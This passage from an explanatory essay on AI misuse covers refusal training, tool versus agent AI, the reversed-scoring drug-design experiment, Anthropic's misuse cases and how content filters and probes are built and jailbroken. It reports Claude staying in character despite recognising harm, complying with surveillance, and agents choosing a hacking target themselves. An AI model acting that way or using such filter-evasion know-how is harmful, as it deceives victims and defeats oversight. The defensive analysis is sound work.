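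O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if it only repeats what a person could have found with the same search engine. A more capable model could add more by explaining the text, comparing it with other papers and answering follow-up questions. Their experiment does not show how much more, because their models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions.

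The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting this to protect them better than ignorance would. The training gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

The first pharmacy assistant has no dangerous knowledge and is no less useful for it, because its table contains only notes on pairs of medicines. The language model would lose much of its usefulness. If its makers remove everything about toxic doses, it can't warn a customer who is about to take one. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to decide which knowledge to remove, because they used an existing set of questions as their target. They acknowledge that real products leave grey areas that people can exploit.

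They do suggest a compromise for models that run on a company's own computers. The company could train the model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a reference database only for users it trusts. For example, it could make the toxicology entries available to a pharmacist but not to an anonymous customer. The finding about supplied information is an advantage here, although the company still has to work out whom to trust.

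### Trained refusal

Removing text from the training data works less well against bad behaviour that requires no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss work by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who trained models without toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents.

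Developers mostly deal with tendencies by training the model to refuse, which makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the capability in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more training on a relevant task can revive the hidden ability. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog summary of O'Brien and colleagues' study, describes refusal training as suppressing knowledge and calls it fragile because so many people have got past it.

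A model trained to refuse will therefore still fail at some rate, whereas a lookup table sets a fixed limit on what it can output. Suppose the pharmacy trains its assistant to decline questions about harming people with medicines, and it declines 999 out of every 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1 per cent for one attempt and about 63 per cent for 1,000. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but that safeguard is outside the model.

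The pharmacy could also weaken the refusals by training the model further on its own documents, as companies often do. Researchers have found that such training can undo safeguards even when nobody intends it. Users of an open-weight model can also do this on purpose.

Generality makes testing harder too. An assistant that discusses only medicines has to recognise a fairly small range of harmful questions, and its makers can try many wordings of each. One that also writes stories, translates letters and plans journeys can receive a harmful request as part of any of these jobs, and training can include only a sample of such requests.

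### Karnofsky's tool and the replies to it

The four limits restrict particular outputs, actions or topics. For very powerful AI systems, some researchers have proposed the broader solution of building them so that they never act.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation now called MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage along with readers' replies. His example is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. He describes tools and agents as programs that share a first step:

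1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. A tool then explains the result to the user. An agent carries out *A*.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in almost any software, and that advanced AI would therefore be a tool by default. He called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. It might misread a question, but it would have no reason to trick anybody. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and leave the decision to a person.

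Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what knowledge to look for. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary programs carry out powerful searches and still only report the results. The route planner supports his objection, because it searches a huge number of routes without interfering with any of them.

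His proposal depends heavily on the person who reads the explanation. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI system that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first plan, but most bad plans are less obviously bad. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that an AI's summary of a plan might leave out the main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. One reader of Karnofsky's critique made the same point with a joke about a program that invites its user to press Enter for world peace, after which only the crickets are left two years later.

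A pharmacist can easily judge a note about two medicines, but would find it harder to judge a year-long treatment plan for a patient who takes 12, especially if the plan rests on thousands of comparisons. The pharmacist's approval therefore gives less protection as the tool becomes able to do more that the pharmacist can't.

Drexler suggests one way to reduce the risk of misleading advice. Suppose a message *m* persuades a patient to take a medicine with probability *f*(*m*), and taking it has benefit *b*. A program that maximises *f*(*m*) × *b* scores higher with any wording that raises *f*, including a false one. A program that only estimates *b* doesn't score higher by persuading anyone. Developers can build the second kind, but Drexler warns that competition may still favour products whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

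Several readers objected that anyone who has a tool can easily make an agent by changing only the final instruction. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself could recommend this. If someone asks for the best plan using all their resources, those resources include the AI system, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Karnofsky argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power over rivals would also ignore safety research, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but if so, the separation of the two steps is only as secure as the people who control the program. The separation also does nothing to prevent misuse, because the user chooses *P*, and a tool that reports its calculations accurately will explain how to achieve a harmful *P*.

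### Services and scientists

Drexler's larger proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is to build many systems that each do a bounded job. According to LessWrong, a service produces a limited result for a given task, within fixed limits on time and resources. A superhuman translator would be a service, and so would a program that designs other programs. Drexler expects AI to keep improving through such programs, without one all-purpose agent in charge. People would still choose the goals, and different services could check each other's work.

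For the pharmacy, this would mean one service that reads prescriptions, another that checks drug interactions and a third that writes leaflets. Each could have its own permissions and closed set of outputs, so the limits that suit narrow systems would still apply even though the services together could do a great deal.

AI companies have since chosen to train one general model and adapt it to many jobs instead, because training a large model from scratch for every task is wasteful. The prescription reader, the interaction checker and the leaflet writer might all be the same model with different instructions. Drexler's structure is still possible, but the limits now have to come from the software around the model, because the model can do much more than any of the three jobs requires.

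Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thought services could make malicious people more powerful, while giving others better ways to detect and defend against them.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors are more pessimistic about current models. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. To help keep it from becoming an agent, they would, for example, give it a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world.

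In his April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) describes today's models as actors that have learned to imitate people and then to please them. People sometimes lie and try to preserve themselves, so a good imitation may do both. He wants to train a model that works more like a psychologist, who tries to understand people without copying them. When a job applicant says "I agree with you", a current model learns to produce that sentence in similar situations. The Scientist AI would record that the applicant said it, which is true even if the applicant was lying, and then estimate how likely each possible reason for saying it is.

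In the short term, Bengio would use the Scientist AI mainly as a guardrail. An untrusted agent would propose an action, and the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would harm someone. Making that prediction requires knowledge of the world but no goals, so the Scientist AI would have no motive to help the agent. Critics have used a theorem to argue against relying on a separate AI guardrail, which is covered with the evidence on content filters.

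Two months after the paper came out, Bengio was still presenting the Scientist AI as a plan, and he told his audience that "it's not obvious we can do that". He also said that very intelligent machines could be dangerous in the wrong hands even if people never lost control of them. So one of the most prominent advocates of non-agentic AI does not think it would prevent misuse.

### Why people turn tools into agents

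Gwern argues in his essay that tools will lose out to agents even if the tools are safer, because agents are more useful. He says people want directions only so that they can get where they are going.

Like Chalmers, Gwern points to the slowness of people, and he uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show how much it limits speed. If one step takes up a fraction *p* of a process, then speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times as fast. Suppose the pharmacy assistant takes 2 seconds to check a prescription and the pharmacist takes 58 seconds to review the result. A faster program can save at most 2 of the 60 seconds, while removing the pharmacist makes the process 30 times as fast. The faster the program gets, the larger the share of the total time the human check takes. Gwern gives Knight Capital as an example, since a high-speed trader could not stay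 profitable if many people had to approve its trades.

Human checks may also become less valuable. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. As the engines improved, the players contributed less, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what winning means. Human checks may still be useful in other work, such as when a pharmacist knows something about a patient that is not in the record.

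Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn faster than one that takes whatever it receives. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, as a tool does, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when not to act, and in a pharmacy it could get that experience by making mistakes with real patients.

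Products from 2025 and 2026 fit the economic part of his argument well. In April 2026, Adam and colleagues described coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code that change files and run commands on a user's computer, and agents that now appear in healthcare and finance. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. That website argues that AI is extremely dangerous, but Bengio also sees a huge commercial incentive to build agents.

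Agents have also become much more capable. In his talk, Bengio cited METR's finding that the length of tasks the best systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other organisations are about four months.

This doesn't show that tools are disappearing, since many agent products still ask for permission before they act, which makes them tools for part of the job. The spread of agents is also weaker evidence for Gwern's claim about intelligence, because companies would sell agents for their convenience even if they were no more intelligent than tools. And much of what these agents can do comes from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and doesn't yet take actions.

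Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move from tools to agents in some places. A law requiring a pharmacist to check every prescription would keep the AI pharmacy assistant a tool, even if the chain could serve its customers 30 times faster without that check.

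## How a tool that works as designed can still do harm

A pharmacist who checks every prescription can catch the AI assistant's mistakes. But if the pharmacist wants to poison someone, the assistant's accurate notes on which medicines not to combine will help. In that case the user supplies the purpose, as in premise 3. The premise is easiest to test on a narrow tool, because nobody suspects it of having aims.

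### A drug-design program with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses a program called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might become drugs. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how such software could be misused. The company's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and admitted they had never considered the question.

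Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with MegaSyn, a tool that generates candidate molecules, in a 2022 journal article that Ekins reproduces in part in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Other models predict how strongly each molecule would act on a chosen target in the body and how toxic it would be. In simplified form, a candidate with predicted activity *a* and predicted toxicity *t* normally scores *a* − *t*, so the search moves towards molecules that are effective and safe. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, which makes the score *a* + *t*.

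In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team used a 2015 Mac and open data. Urbina told the magazine that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

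The program searched for exactly what the people running it had asked for, so it was neither malfunctioning nor misaligned with them. Removing its information about toxicity would be a poor fix, because the company needs that information to keep poisonous molecules out of its drug candidates. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes the same problem in biological models. A model that designs antibodies against influenza can also help someone make a virus better at attaching to human cells.

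The experiment is a slightly awkward example of premise 3, because the users were also the makers and could edit the scoring. A customer who could only enter a target and read the results could not have reversed the scoring. So a maker can keep a narrow tool within its intended limits as long as users have no access to its objective. But this protects only the maker's own copy, and Urbina and colleagues note that similar open-source software is readily available.

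One reply to the experiment is that it produced only designs. Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, and their toxicity is only a prediction. Someone who wanted to use one would still have to find a way to make it, obtain the ingredients and avoid poisoning themselves. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* accepts this but says the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program, whether or not any particular molecule is as toxic as predicted. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) replies that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents and hardly needs AI to invent more.

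Both replies are reasons to expect less harm from the program, but neither is a reason to think the harmful purpose came from anyone but its users. The researchers were still worried enough to withhold details of their method. Ekins says the editor and reviewers then cut more details.

### Safety as a property of the situation

A language model is much harder to confine than MegaSyn, and users can give it a new purpose without editing anything. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it, for what and in what surroundings. They think developers can't build a model that nobody can misuse, just as they can't build a computer that is useless to criminals.

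Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a project deadline that asks the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal never has to give the model.

Suppose two people send a model the same request for an email asking colleagues to read an attached schedule. One has a schedule to attach, and the other has a file that steals passwords. Any rule that depends only on the request must give both people the same answer. If the model refuses, it turns away the honest person, and if it writes the email, it helps the criminal. A more intelligent model, or a human secretary who saw only the request, would have the same problem, because the information that separates the two people isn't in the request.

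Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse all emails. They find the same pattern with misleading information and homework cheating. Misleading but true information can do more damage on social media than false information, and they cite research that found its effect on vaccine hesitancy was 50 times as large. So a propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a falsehood, by having it summarise real news stories and then adding the misleading context themselves. A student who cheats on homework also sends the same question as someone who is curious.

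The argument is strongest when the harmful and harmless requests are identical. They often differ, because people who mean harm sometimes say so or ask for something few others would want. How useful a filter can be depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question. The phishing example proves only that some misuse will get past any safeguard that relies on the request alone.

### Outputs that are harmful in nearly any hands

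Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. In both cases the output itself is the problem, so no information about the user is needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out the mistake. A model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, so it can reliably refuse the harmful requests only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay and added that many developers do exactly that because they consider the tradeoff worthwhile. Hardly anyone would accept a similar ban on writing emails.

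A model can prevent misuse without recognising it if its developers are willing to have it refuse harmless requests of the same kind as well. That is easier to justify when the harmless uses are few or unimportant, or when the harm would be very great. Almost no one has a harmless use for a complete plan to kill thousands of people, so developers lose little by building the model to refuse requests like that.

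Biology is a harder case. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist, which they took as a sign that the approach was hopeless. The AI company Anthropic has since adopted a narrower restriction. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company released recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research questions, including ones with beneficial uses. The company judged the possible harm great enough to justify refusing some honest scientists.

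In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes such as developing new painkillers. The company's biological filter let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no such filter could by itself both allow the benefits of this research and prevent the harms. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to users it has vetted.

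*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in training models to refuse. They think the main defences have to be elsewhere, for example in the email scanners that protect the targets of phishing.

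### Ordinary functions in harmful plans

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that companies published too little for anyone to judge how well they detected misuse. Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, is one of the fullest accounts so far. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission). Some of the cases involve technically advanced hacking, but in others the model did ordinary office work.

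One person in Kenya used Claude to produce political posts in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user chose the messages and hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts that looked as if they came from ordinary citizens. The same person used an identical template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts had reached or influenced real people.

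This case fits the phishing argument only partly. The user told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous, so the request revealed that something was dishonest. But that instruction didn't distinguish the political posts from the advertising, because the shop posts were supposed to look spontaneous too. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse a good deal of ordinary marketing.

In another case, a studio in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI characters that talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had to buy coins once they ran out of free ones. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and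 do other things that Claude could not.

The studio's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which many people knowingly use and enjoy. According to Anthropic, nobody could have seen the deception or the charges from any single conversation. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that the person was being harmed, for instance when someone disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. Missing context therefore explains most of this failure, but a model that acted on the signs it had would have prevented some of it.

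In the third case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look up suppliers, write emails asking for prices, and draft documents for government tenders. The orders included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, and a separate contract was for a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. Anthropic believes the customers were mostly in the Russian government and defence industry, although it couldn't confirm this for every order. It says such work is particularly hard to detect because each request seems "individually mundane".

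But the same user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Someone reading the whole account could have worked out this purpose, although most of the individual requests, such as price enquiries, did not reveal it.

### Whose purpose it is

These cases support premise 3, but "user" is too simple a word. On the dating apps, the people typing to Claude were the victims. The purpose came from the studio, which wrote the instructions and never appeared in the conversations.

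The person giving the instructions may not know their purpose either, because the people who set it may be several steps removed. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them what the programme was for. If one of these researchers had asked a chatbot for help, even a perfect lie detector would have detected no deception.

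Premise 3 also becomes less reliable when the system is an agent. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated much of the attack, but people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which is consistent with the premise. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit the premise, because OpenAI had given its agents a different purpose and they chose the target themselves. Although most harmful purposes come from people, a maker still has to allow for a system that finds its own way to cause harm.

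### What a company's report on its own product can show

Anthropic can see things that outsiders cannot, including whole conversations, payment details and links between accounts, so its report is good evidence that people have tried to use a leading model for fraud, propaganda, spying and weapons work. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* welcomes this evidence because much of the earlier debate about AI and biology was hypothetical, and advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to them.

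The report can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They also include only misuse that the company found. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is larger, but it also leaves out undetected misuse, so the 832 accounts could be all of those that misused the model in this way or only 1 per cent of them.

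The evidence doesn't fully support the Nuclear Threat Initiative's claim that safeguards and detection keep the risks manageable. The report describes safeguards that worked and others that failed, but it doesn't include anyone who escaped notice.

Outsiders also have to take much of the detail on trust. In its biological cases, the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents, partly to protect the scientists involved. It says it does not claim these scientists intended harm. If misuse means deliberate harm, these cases may not include any misuse, only risky research by people who were hiding from the company's controls.

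Anthropic has commercial reasons to appear both responsible and technically impressive. The National (2026) quotes one critic on X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that journalists repeat it without asking questions. That is partly fair, but some of the cases have outside support. OpenAI supplied the tip that led to the Kenyan account, and Anthropic says that one surveillance case matches an earlier investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The report also includes unflattering material, such as the company's admission that Claude complied with a surveillance operation over many sessions without any intervention. Covert tests by outsiders, such as the US Government Accountability Office, provide a check that does not depend on a company's own account.

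It is hard to tell from such a report what difference the model made. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and tries to estimate this in terms of speed, scale and depth. But it saw only what people did with Claude, and had no similar group of fraudsters or propagandists working without AI for comparison.

### Uplift

A burglar who asks a chatbot when a shop closes learns nothing that isn't on the sign on the door. The request is still part of a burglary, but refusing it would not prevent the burglary. Misuse therefore matters only to the extent that the tool adds to what the person could already do.

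Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk, and they reported that it varies by harm. In an assessment with others, they judged that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software weaknesses, but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent. The first judgement dates from 2024 and may no longer hold. Anthropic now says that individuals have hacked many victims in campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

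Many virologists doubt that AI adds much in biology. In interviews for *Virologist Opinions*, they had trouble seeing why anyone planning to misuse biology would need it, since deadly options already exist in nature. They also said AI tools had given them wrong or incomplete answers, though they expected the tools to improve. These are informed opinions, but measuring how much a tool helps requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has the tool.

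*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

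The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, where 1 would mean the models made no difference.

Too few people in either group succeeded to conclude that the models were useless. One more success in the group with language models would have brought the two rates almost level, at 6.5 and 6.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group would succeed. They calculated that, with the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance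 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that the main result was uninformative. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the language models helped at all. A large effect on the average task looks unlikely, but a modest one is more likely than not.

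Other results point the same way. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with language models also reached the task's goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across the tasks. This progress could matter outside the trial, where someone with more than eight weeks might eventually finish.

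Participants who had language models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

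The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and let people attempt some of the steps separately. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and beginners often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, while experts can. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher drafted a complete grant application with Claude in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The trial wasn't designed to measure that sort of uplift, which mainly saves time for people who already have the expertise.

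The models are also out of date. They came from mid-2025 and included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says Opus 4 was well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

Later trials will also have to choose what to compare a new model with. If researchers compare each model only with the one before it, four successive models could each multiply the success rate by a seemingly modest 1.3, and together multiply it by almost 2.9 (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86). Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their participants with people who had no language models.

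## What a content filter can and cannot tell

The volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial used language models without the safety classifiers that companies run for ordinary customers. Under premise 4, a safeguard has only text and account data to work on, and a content filter usually has only the text. How much the filter can tell depends on which text it gets, how rare malicious requests are and how many times one person can try.

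### From word lists to the model's internals

The simplest filter is a word list. The pharmacy could make its assistant refuse any message that contains "poison" or "overdose". This takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone can read the list and see why it blocked a message. But it would block a parent asking whether two tablets are an overdose for a toddler, and it would let through a poisoner who asks which medicines are dangerous together. Some chatbot filters now work in two stages, as O'Brien and colleagues' training-data filter did.

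A trained classifier is a second model that reads the whole request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of each kind, which software rewords and translates. The developers train the classifier on these examples and on harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the constitution and repeat the process.

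The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the score at which it blocks. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Classifiers distinguish the two better when they are larger or trained on more examples, but larger classifiers cost more to run.

A classifier that reads only the request has to predict the model's answer. An answer classifier reads the reply while the model is still producing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the program stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.72. The user gets the first three tokens but not the fourth. The program can't take back what the user has already read, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful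 answer from its opening. The classifier also depends on other software to stop the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

An answer may also be hard to judge without the question. "Yes, that amount is enough" can be good advice for someone with a headache, but it is dangerous if the person has asked how to harm a relative. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request as the answer is being written. Their version took about 50 per cent more computation than separate request and answer classifiers, because it used a larger model to read the answers.

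Another kind of filter does not read text at all. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce many intermediate numbers, called activations, which the program normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A single odd token can produce a high total, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens each have a total of −2 and one has a total of 8. The 8 alone would give a probability of 0.9997. The average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16 = −1.375, which gives a probability of about 0.20.

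A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past safeguards, their best probe had a failure rate of about 1.4 per cent, almost as low as a separate classifier's. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe.

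Anthropic compares the probe's signal to a gut intuition, though it is only a weighted sum. It also says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. That would be an advantage, but a probe still has no information about what the user plans to do, so it can't distinguish an honest sender from a phisher when their requests are identical. Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by using its strictest filters on subjects where few people need detailed help for a harmless purpose.

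### When almost every request is innocent

Suppose people send a chatbot 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. The base rate, or the share of requests that are malicious, is 1 in 100,000. A filter that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would stop 99 of the 100 malicious requests. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

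If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and *f* is its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is this small, *f* matters far more than *s*. Raising *s* from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more malicious request a day, while cutting *f* from 1 to 0.05 per cent would spare about 95,000 innocent ones. Even with that lower *f*, the filter would flag about 5,000 innocent requests a day, and about one flag in 50 would be correct.

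Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. If staff spent one minute on each, the first filter would create more than 200 eight-hour shifts of work every day, and the second about 11. A company could plausibly pay for 11 shifts a day, but it could not reasonably close every flagged account, because it would shut out about 50 innocent people for each malicious one.

The company can also send flagged requests to a better filter. The first filter, which uses little compute, can then have a high false-positive rate, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

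The figure of 100 malicious requests is illustrative. Companies don't know the true number, because they can count only the misuse they detect. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, about two in three of the requests flagged by the filter with a 0.05 per cent false-positive rate would be malicious. The same filter's flags can therefore be much more reliable in a service that attracts many malicious users than in a general-purpose chatbot.

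### Repeated attempts

Someone whose request the filter blocks can usually send another, so a small miss rate adds up, as it did for the pharmacy assistant's refusals. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. A filter will normally give the same message the same score every time, so sending a blocked message 100 times is no better than sending it once. New wordings can also fail together if the filter detects the subject in all of them, and the company may close the account long before the hundredth attempt. But people learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first. A filter can also miss most attempts of a certain kind, such as those in a language that was rare in its training data.

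When a harmful project needs many answers, the defender would benefit if the attacker's chance of getting each one were independent of the others. Sharma and colleagues modelled a complex scientific process as a series of steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed that an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They present this as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

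The calculation fails if one method gets past the filter at every step. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on most questions in a subject. Anthropic tests mainly for universal jailbreaks because a beginner needs help with many steps and often can't tell which answers are wrong.

Independence also matters when filters are combined. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of malicious requests and their misses are independent, only 0.01 per cent get past both, but if they miss exactly the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute than a text classifier.

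### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best-documented example of these methods. For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards.

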